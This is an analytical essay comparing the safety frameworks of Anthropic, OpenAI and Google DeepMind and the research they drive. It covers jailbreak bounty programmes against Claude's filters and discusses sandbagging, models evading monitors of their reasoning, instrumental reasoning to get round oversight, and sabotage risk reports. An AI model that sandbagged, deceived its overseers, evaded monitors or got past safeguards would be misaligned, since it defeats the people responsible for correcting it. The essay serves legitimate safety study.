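Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the better a model is at it, the less a test reveals. OpenAI suggests that researchers could find a way to draw out the model's real ability, or the company could assume a cautious upper bound on it. With the upper bound, the company could decide on a release without learning why the model had underperformed. An exploratory researcher would want to know why, and would probably also ask whether the model underperforms outside tests.

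The Research Categories are the part of OpenAI's framework closest to a request for exploratory research. They cover behaviour for which researchers have no settled theory or standard test. The work still has a practical purpose, since a capability may later become a Tracked Category or change what counts as an adequate safeguard. Stokes would probably have classed it with Pasteur's work, as basic research motivated by a practical use.

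OpenAI's appendix on misaligned models describes research on behaviour in more detail, though only as examples. To argue that a model holds to human values in unfamiliar situations, testers would build environments that probe the limits of those values, and staff would search user reports and monitoring records for unexpected failures. To argue that the model follows instructions, they would test it at large scale in realistic settings. Lying to appease a user would count against that claim, so a study of flattery could be relevant.

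But OpenAI doesn't require this kind of evidence in every case. For each plausible way that a misaligned model could do severe harm, the company may instead argue that the model can't act autonomously, that overseers would catch it, that the system around it prevents the harm, or some combination of these. A laboratory that trusted its containment could therefore satisfy the framework with very little study of the model's behaviour.

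The requirement also applies to few models. Among the High thresholds, only the one for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This also leaves the amount of research open, since either an afternoon or a year of testing could count as evidence.

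Because of legal requirements, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework. Its levels for loss of control depend partly on whether a model can evade people or programs that read its written reasoning, so assessing them requires research on behaviour. But OpenAI calls most of these levels "exploratory", meaning provisional. It also thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than evaluations beforehand, which gives it less reason to build a test for manipulation.

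### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework that would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but gave no date.

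The delay matters because the April 2025 version doesn't fully specify safeguards for Critical capabilities, the highest level. In that version, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It then rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity while the April 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI described the stronger safeguards for Astra in its announcement of the rating, so the framework leaves out much of the research that OpenAI now needs.

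Since August, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. To build such classifiers, researchers have to learn which internal patterns are signs of trouble, so interpretability research has an immediate use. Axios also reports that OpenAI is devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act.

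By November the requests were more specific. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and also studies what affects it. The second task is open-ended, because almost any change to training might make a model's reasoning more or less informative.

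Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes a proposal from OpenAI, published on 30 November, that would go further. Laboratories would share a series of capability thresholds, probably based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Because these thresholds would measure general ability, a laboratory wouldn't need a separate test of biology or hacking to know that it had reached one. To get permission to pass the first threshold, it would mainly need convincing research showing that people could still monitor its models. So far, OpenAI has only proposed this for the industry and has not made it part of its own framework.

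### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations to look for signs that a model is approaching one of the company's Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, the company described these evaluations as the core of a wider assessment (Google DeepMind, 2025). Staff also identify risks systematically, analyse the model's capabilities more broadly and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

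An early warning requires research that a simple pass mark does not. To predict whether Heron will soon be able to plan a cyberattack, its developer must work out which easier skills come first and how quickly models tend to progress from one to the next. The systematic search for risks might also leave room for exploration, since somebody has to notice dangers that no existing level covers. There is more room if the staff who do the search may experiment with models than if they mostly discuss risks they already know about.

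Google DeepMind's September 2025 version of its framework added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A convincing test would probably need human volunteers, so that researchers could compare their views before and after conversations with a model. OpenAI's legal framework relies more on monitoring after release, so the same risk can lead to less experimental research there.

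Google DeepMind first addressed misalignment with what it called an "exploratory approach centered on instrumental reasoning" (quoted by AI for Less Suffering). Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal, which could include getting round human oversight. The September 2025 version of the company's framework added protocols for models that might speed up or automate AI research, including models used at large scale inside the company. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, the April 2026 version merged the domains of misalignment and AI research.

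Instrumental reasoning, like the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, is a capability rather than a tendency. Capabilities are a sensible place to start for weaker models, because a model that can't deceive its overseers is fairly safe whatever its inclinations. Researchers can also test the ability to deceive directly by instructing a model to try. Once a model succeeds, they can learn little more from the test and need other evidence about how the model will behave.

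Some of that evidence could come from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the framework as requiring an internal body to approve a documented safety case before wide deployment. It also notes that Google DeepMind is still developing some of its monitoring tools. According to the commentary on version 3.1, the new governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgment. If so, the members of the approving body largely determine how much research on behaviour is enough.

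### How the three documents compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Tracked: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. For research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and a combined domain for misalignment and AI research |
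| Evidence required | Capability and alignment evaluations, with a written assessment of each threat and of overall risk | Automated evaluations before covered deployments, deeper studies on request, reports on capabilities and safeguards | Early-warning evaluations, a wider risk assessment and a safety case |
| Research on model behaviour requested | Systematic alignment assessments; evidence about tendencies to deceive, manipulate or sabotage | Research on sandbagging and undermining safeguards; studies of behaviour as one of several ways to argue that a misaligned model is safe | Mainly tests of abilities such as stealth and situational awareness |
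| Topics absent | A separate threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or persuasion; everyday behaviour such as flattery | Persuasion; many gradual harms; flattery, except as possible evidence of misalignment | Apparently, any level for flattery or similar everyday behaviour |

Anthropic's framework has no separate row for cyberattacks, even though cybersecurity is where OpenAI first declared a model Critical. A researcher who studies hacking may therefore be able to cite a threshold to justify her work at OpenAI but need a different justification at Anthropic. She can't judge how dangerous the subject is from either company's choice.

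None of the three documents sets a threshold for flattery, or for a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Labs can still study these behaviors under other policies. OpenAI, for instance, writes that it studies its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, outside the Preparedness Framework. But researchers on such projects can't tell their managers that a launch depends on their work, as those who run the biology evaluations can.

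### Requests and resources

A framework shows what research a company asks for, but it is weak evidence of how many people do that research. Anthropic's plan for alignment assessments is a single bullet point, and the work it describes could occupy two people or fifty. Comparing the number of clauses about behaviour with the number about weapons would reveal very little about how staff or computing power is divided between them.

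OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing its policy, oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Neither company says how much is sufficient. Anthropic's policy once mentioned a figure of 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, but the October 2024 version replaced it with a more general requirement.

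In the change log for that version, Anthropic also comments on how staff spent their time, which is rare. It found that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is direct evidence that a framework displaced research, although the displaced research was also about thresholds.

A company may also write down work it is already doing. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections, for example, covers systems it had in place long before the current text. The promise can't have created this year the jobs working on those systems, though it might save some of them in a future round of cuts.

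OpenAI explained more about its priorities in its August announcement than in its framework. It said stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of projects were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, but did not say which of those projects had priority.

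## Research on biological and chemical misuse: safeguards and uplift trials

Anthropic's research on biological and chemical misuse is the clearest case of a threshold leading to a research programme. The threshold concerns whether a model could help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons, and it led Anthropic to build filters that screen Claude's conversations. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial to test whether AI models help such people. The filters have done well in tests, but the trial left it unclear whether they were needed.

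### What the ASL-3 standard required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the threshold that applied when the company first activated ASL-3. A model that crossed the threshold had to meet two standards. The security standard protects the model's weights from theft and prompted a large effort of its own. The deployment standard protects against misuse, and to meet it Anthropic had to judge its safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question".

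The policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025 this rule applied to Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but launched it with them as a precaution.

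Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures for each criterion of the deployment standard. For threat modelling, Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts. For "defence in depth", it supplemented its real-time filters with slower checks afterwards, bug bounties and intelligence about attackers. The bounties and intelligence are still part of its policy. Staff aimed to fix new weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some filters so that legitimate scientists are not blocked. The protections also had to work when customers used Claude through another company's service.

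The experts' advice also shaped the research question. They told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time, often fails, and would usually require repeated help. A single leaked fact therefore matters little, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use a simple model to show why this focus makes sense. They assume that at each step of a process, an attacker gets a detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, the best rate any of their testers managed, and a partial answer otherwise. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. This overstates the protection, because real attackers could try again or look up a missing step elsewhere, and Sharma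 and colleagues call the model illustrative.

### Filters trained on written rules

Sharma and colleagues' method begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. (It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character.) Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without the permitted categories, the filters would block too many harmless questions.

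The researchers then generate questions and answers in each category using a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse. They translate and rephrase these examples for variety, add mock attacks written by a model, and train two classifiers on the whole collection. One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop Claude mid-sentence. If the threat changes, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new training data, which suits a framework whose thresholds also change.

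To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

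The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. In automated tests using questions about chemical weapons, an improved version of the filters reduced the success rate of simulated attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

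These results look better together than separately because they come from different versions of the system. People had attacked the strict prototype, but the low refusal rate was measured on a later version that had faced only automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a protected model for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

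Automatic grading was another weak point. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in the first programme mainly exploited its flaws rather than defeating the filters. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, and it means some of the recorded successes would have been of little use to a real attacker.

### Making the filters cheap

Increasing the computing required by nearly a quarter is a lot for a precaution that may not be necessary. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two filters with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to defeat but needed 50 per cent more computing, so they added a less compute-intensive filter that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

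In the final version, that first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. For one of Google's openly available models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When they ran the final system alongside real traffic for a month, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of that traffic to the second stage.

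| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate filters | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most convincing result is the fall in extra computing, from 23.7 per cent for the first generation to roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic. The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's headline figure of 87 per cent, which compares the final rate of 0.05 with the 0.38 in the first paper. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is just under a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

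The evidence on robustness is even thinner. At the older design's rate, testers would have found an average of three or four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were no better and each attempt were independent, they would still have found one or none about one time in nine. The final system probably is better, since the researchers also had evidence from a fixed set of attacks, but one weakness is not much evidence for estimating a rate.

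Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Paid volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to what the most capable attackers can do. Anthropic has since set a public goal of developing automated red-teaming that outperforms the hundreds of people in its reward programme.

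### Whether the policy caused the research

Several pieces of evidence link this work to the Responsible Scaling Policy. While its teams were still building the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic published non-binding plans for them with four main layers of defence. In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues describe their research as part of the company's commitments under the policy. The order of events also fits, as the policy came first, then the prototype, then the launch of a model with the filters.

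Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, has written that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. In his view, Anthropic would not have reached its present level of robustness without this policy or one very like it.

He attributes much of the effect to coordination. To deploy a classifier, engineers have to integrate it into production systems and keep its running costs low, while other staff handle complaints, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure that partner companies run the same protections. Many of these people have other priorities and their own views about what is dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the executive responsible for it could follow decisions across departments. A research group working alone might have published the same classifier without getting it deployed.

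But Karnofsky is also unsure whether the goal deserved all the energy and priority it received. He considers helping novices with chemical and biological weapons a serious danger, but not among the highest-stakes ones that he expects his readers to care about most. As a leading advocate of such policies, he has reason to credit them with results, so his doubt about this one carries some weight. However, he doesn't name a project that Anthropic gave up to build the filters.

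The policy's influence is easier to see in the specific problem Sharma and colleagues chose than in their decision to study jailbreaks at all. They might have studied jailbreaks without the policy, since they cite a substantial literature, much of it from outside Anthropic, and any company selling a chatbot has reasons to prevent misuse. But they focused on a narrow range of weapons questions and on attacks that work across all of it, and they limited computing power and refusals to what a commercial product could tolerate. Researchers who were simply curious about jailbreaks would have had little reason to spend months reducing the computing power required.

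OpenAI has built similar filters, and Anthropic cites the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5 model as an example. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system also has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, so the company had a reason similar to Anthropic's to build the system.

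OpenAI and Anthropic have similar frameworks and similar filters, but this is weak evidence that the frameworks led to the filters, because both companies were also responding to the same danger. OpenAI's first stage has to recognise a subject, while Anthropic's has to detect attempts to get round the safeguards, which is probably the harder research problem. This difference suggests that a threshold can lead a company to study misuse without determining which scientific questions it pursues.

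### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The filters are worth having only if a model would otherwise give dangerous help, and tests on a computer can't fully establish that. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore put novices in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio. Both had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

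The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They switched off the models' safety classifiers to measure how much the models could help, rather than how well the filters worked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

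Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells, and the core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received the goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

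Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes, different results for one or two people could have reversed it.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold, but reached it among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on this task. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

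After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 5 in 100 novices would complete such a task without AI, the central estimate is that about 7 would with it, with a plausible range from just under 4 to 13. They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, its results deserve less confidence than those of a planned analysis.

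The researchers had expected a much clearer answer. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of participants would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the completion rates the researchers saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people who have never handled living cells learn more by watching someone do it.

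This result does not settle the debate about AI and biological weapons. It gives sceptics some support, because the models did not measurably increase the number of people who finished, even though the organisers had provided the laboratory and materials. But the participants had only eight weeks and might have used the models more effectively with better training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and both AI models and people's skill in using them have advanced since.

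### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls its position on biological risk a "zone of ambiguity" because its quick tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but don't show that it is high either. A model can answer experts' questions correctly and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory. Nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still regarded the evidence as ambiguous.

One difficulty with uplift trials is that models improve faster than anyone can complete a serious trial of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while Hong and colleagues' participants were still in the laboratory, and the results came out the following February. They therefore applied to models that their developers had already surpassed. An alarming result would have been more useful than a reassuring one, since later models are unlikely to give less help.

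A larger trial would give a clearer answer but would probably lengthen the delay. Based on a rough calculation from the completion rate without AI, a trial would need about 600 participants, four times as many as the existing one, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The existing trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. A laboratory could recruit continuously and give each new group the latest models, but it would have to fund a permanent programme and would have fewer participants for each model.

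Ambiguity affected the two kinds of research differently. Under the policy's rule for doubtful cases, work on the filters went ahead without waiting for the trial. The trial could have shown that the filters were unnecessary, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might return to lighter protections if a model turned out not to need the stronger ones. The filters are now cheap to run, so the company has much less to gain financially from finding out whether they are needed.

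Ambiguity also reduced the policy's effect outside the company. Anthropic had hoped to cite the crossing of a threshold when urging governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty made for a weak case. Better measurement is therefore still valuable for public policy, even if Anthropic no longer needs it to decide whether to run a filter.

### General findings and open questions

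Two of the findings apply beyond weapons, and other developers could use them to screen for fraud or to monitor AI agents. Sharma and colleagues found that filters become more robust as they get larger and as their training data grows in amount and variety. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers.

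Hong and colleagues' trial is also relevant to any claim about what AI does for people at work, because it is a concrete example of strong test scores failing to turn into finished tasks. Recording small steps let them detect an effect that counting only successes would have missed, and researchers studying how AI affects students or programmers could use the same method.

The probe is an unusual case because Anthropic says the technique builds on its interpretability research. Research that was not aimed at any particular threshold made a required safeguard much cheaper, much as Stokes would have expected of work that seeks understanding and also has a use. This gives even a laboratory that cares only about meeting its commitments a practical reason to fund such research. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe picks up something the separate classifier misses, but they do not identify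 what it is.

Claude was trained to refuse dangerous requests, but without the filters it blocked only 14 per cent of the simulated attacks. It may have failed to recognise what people were asking for, or it may have recognised the danger and answered anyway. Finding out which happened could help with many other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic could meet the deployment standard without knowing, because a filter outside the model stops a harmful answer whatever the reason for it.

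In the trial, participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although they could have shown a model what was in front of them. Hong and colleagues cannot tell how much of the lack of benefit from heavier use was due to the models' limitations and how much to participants failing to elicit information the models could have provided. They collected chat logs and search histories throughout the trial, so a researcher could begin to investigate this without repeating it with another 153 people.

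## Research on autonomy and misalignment: from capability tests to risk reports

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on how much AI models speed up the company's own work. Anthropic has no simple count of this, as researchers had of the novices who finished the biology trial. Its staff used to test for it with sets of programming and research tasks, but models now do so well on these that the scores are little help in deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic has turned to written arguments about risk, which need evidence about what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. As a result, interpretability and other basic research now inform release decisions, although Anthropic was already doing much of that research.

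### What counts as automated research

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. In principle the threshold covers other fields, such as energy and robotics, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

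The test for acceleration requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a large part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

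A doubled rate means two years' normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold in a single year.

This is more demanding than it sounds. If AI models doubled the rate of algorithmic progress while computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would improve 9-fold and the total gain would be 27-fold, only one and a half times the normal rate of progress. To reach an 81-fold gain with the same growth in computing power, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its usual rate. Making every researcher twice as productive might not even double the rate of algorithmic progress, since, as Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the output.

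Anthropic settled another ambiguity in July 2026 by deciding that AI models do not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose easy discoveries were running out, so that progress without AI would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, but AI models kept it at 9-fold. This would not count, even though the models would have doubled the rate of progress (two successive 3-fold gains make a 9-fold gain). Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and offsetting a slowdown need not lead there. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

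### Why fixed tests stopped settling the question

An early Anthropic test of autonomy had five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and the warning line was 50 per cent success across the set. This is a sensible test for weak models, because a model that fails under such generous rules is probably a long way from doing a researcher's job. But a model with only a 7 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt would pass it about half the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is reliable.

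In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using evaluations fixed in advance to judge whether a model had reached one of its thresholds. It explained that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, which at the time still rested mainly on the model's abilities.

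That case became difficult to make with Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The relevant threshold then was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the policy required Anthropic to explain in writing the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" for both models and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

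When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report, on the danger of a model undermining the company's work, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had determined that its policy did not yet require one. The requirement to study a model's tendencies no longer depended on its task scores.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows what can go wrong when a company uses an estimate of a model's ability to decide whether to run a safeguard. Whatever tests led OpenAI to underestimate its model, studying the model's tendencies might have given the company a reason to monitor it anyway.

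Longer tasks haven't solved the problem. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solves most of an internal set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR tested an early version and still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, though it said it was uncertain. A laboratory also has to choose which problems are worth a month of work, and a test that supplies the problems doesn't measure that ability.

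### Two statements in two days

Anthropic also tried to measure the pace of progress directly by inviting METR to review internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and to interview its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was developing AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, partly to avoid helping others go faster, and McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check.

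Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared four days later, on 9 November. The two names refer to the same model, with looser safeguards for vetted users of Mythos. In the system card, its report on tests of the model, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told prospective investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

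Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks the model itself should count. He cites a central estimate of 1.88 for the acceleration, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Zvi is right that these figures can't rule out a doubling, though they don't establish one. Anthropic also found that a change of slope now described its capability scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before. A change of slope is closer to the kind of acceleration the threshold describes.

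Whether a model is judged to have crossed a threshold depends heavily on the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.88 against a threshold of 2 would probably not have satisfied the rule for doubtful cases that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The current wording includes no safety margin, and the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is.

The determination could lead to more outside scrutiny. Anthropic has promised a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a model over this threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. It has also promised to delay development if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. But the November determination is based on future models, so Anthropic could argue that neither promise applies to its current models.

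### A risk argument in eight claims

In the policy, Anthropic expects the argument about misaligned models to change as the models improve. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can rely heavily on what its models cannot do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer will need some combination of restricted access, monitoring, capability tests and evidence about the models' tendencies.

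The August 2026 Risk Report contains this fuller kind of argument. Anthropic divides it into eight claims, separating known problems from ones it may have missed, and pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. The table sets these claims beside the changes Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 in November, as Zvi summarises them.

| Claim in the August Risk Report | Position with Mythos 5.2 |
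|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capabilities stronger, but Anthropic thinks the argument holds |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Unchanged |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Weaker support, same conclusion |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker support, same conclusion |
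| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Unchanged |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Unchanged |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Unchanged |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Unchanged |

Only the first claim is mainly about capabilities, and it takes up about nine pages of the report. The three claims on misalignment take up about 17 pages and the two on safeguards about ten, so a laboratory that had only capability tests could not have written most of this argument.

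Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

Combining these arguments makes sense if they have different weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose two checks each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. But if both fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, together they may miss it nearly as often as either does alone. To know how far to trust the combined conclusion, researchers have to find out when their methods fail together, which is as much a scientific question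 as a compliance one.

Anthropic's procedures add some further checks. Its experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version. The August report also includes Claude's two-page review of the misalignment assessment. A reader might discount that review, because Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could manipulate evidence if they do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

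Between Risk Reports, Anthropic updates its conclusions in system cards, usually by comparing the new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk for its latest models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A study of a model's tendencies should warn of such incidents, so the revision counts somewhat against the earlier assessments.

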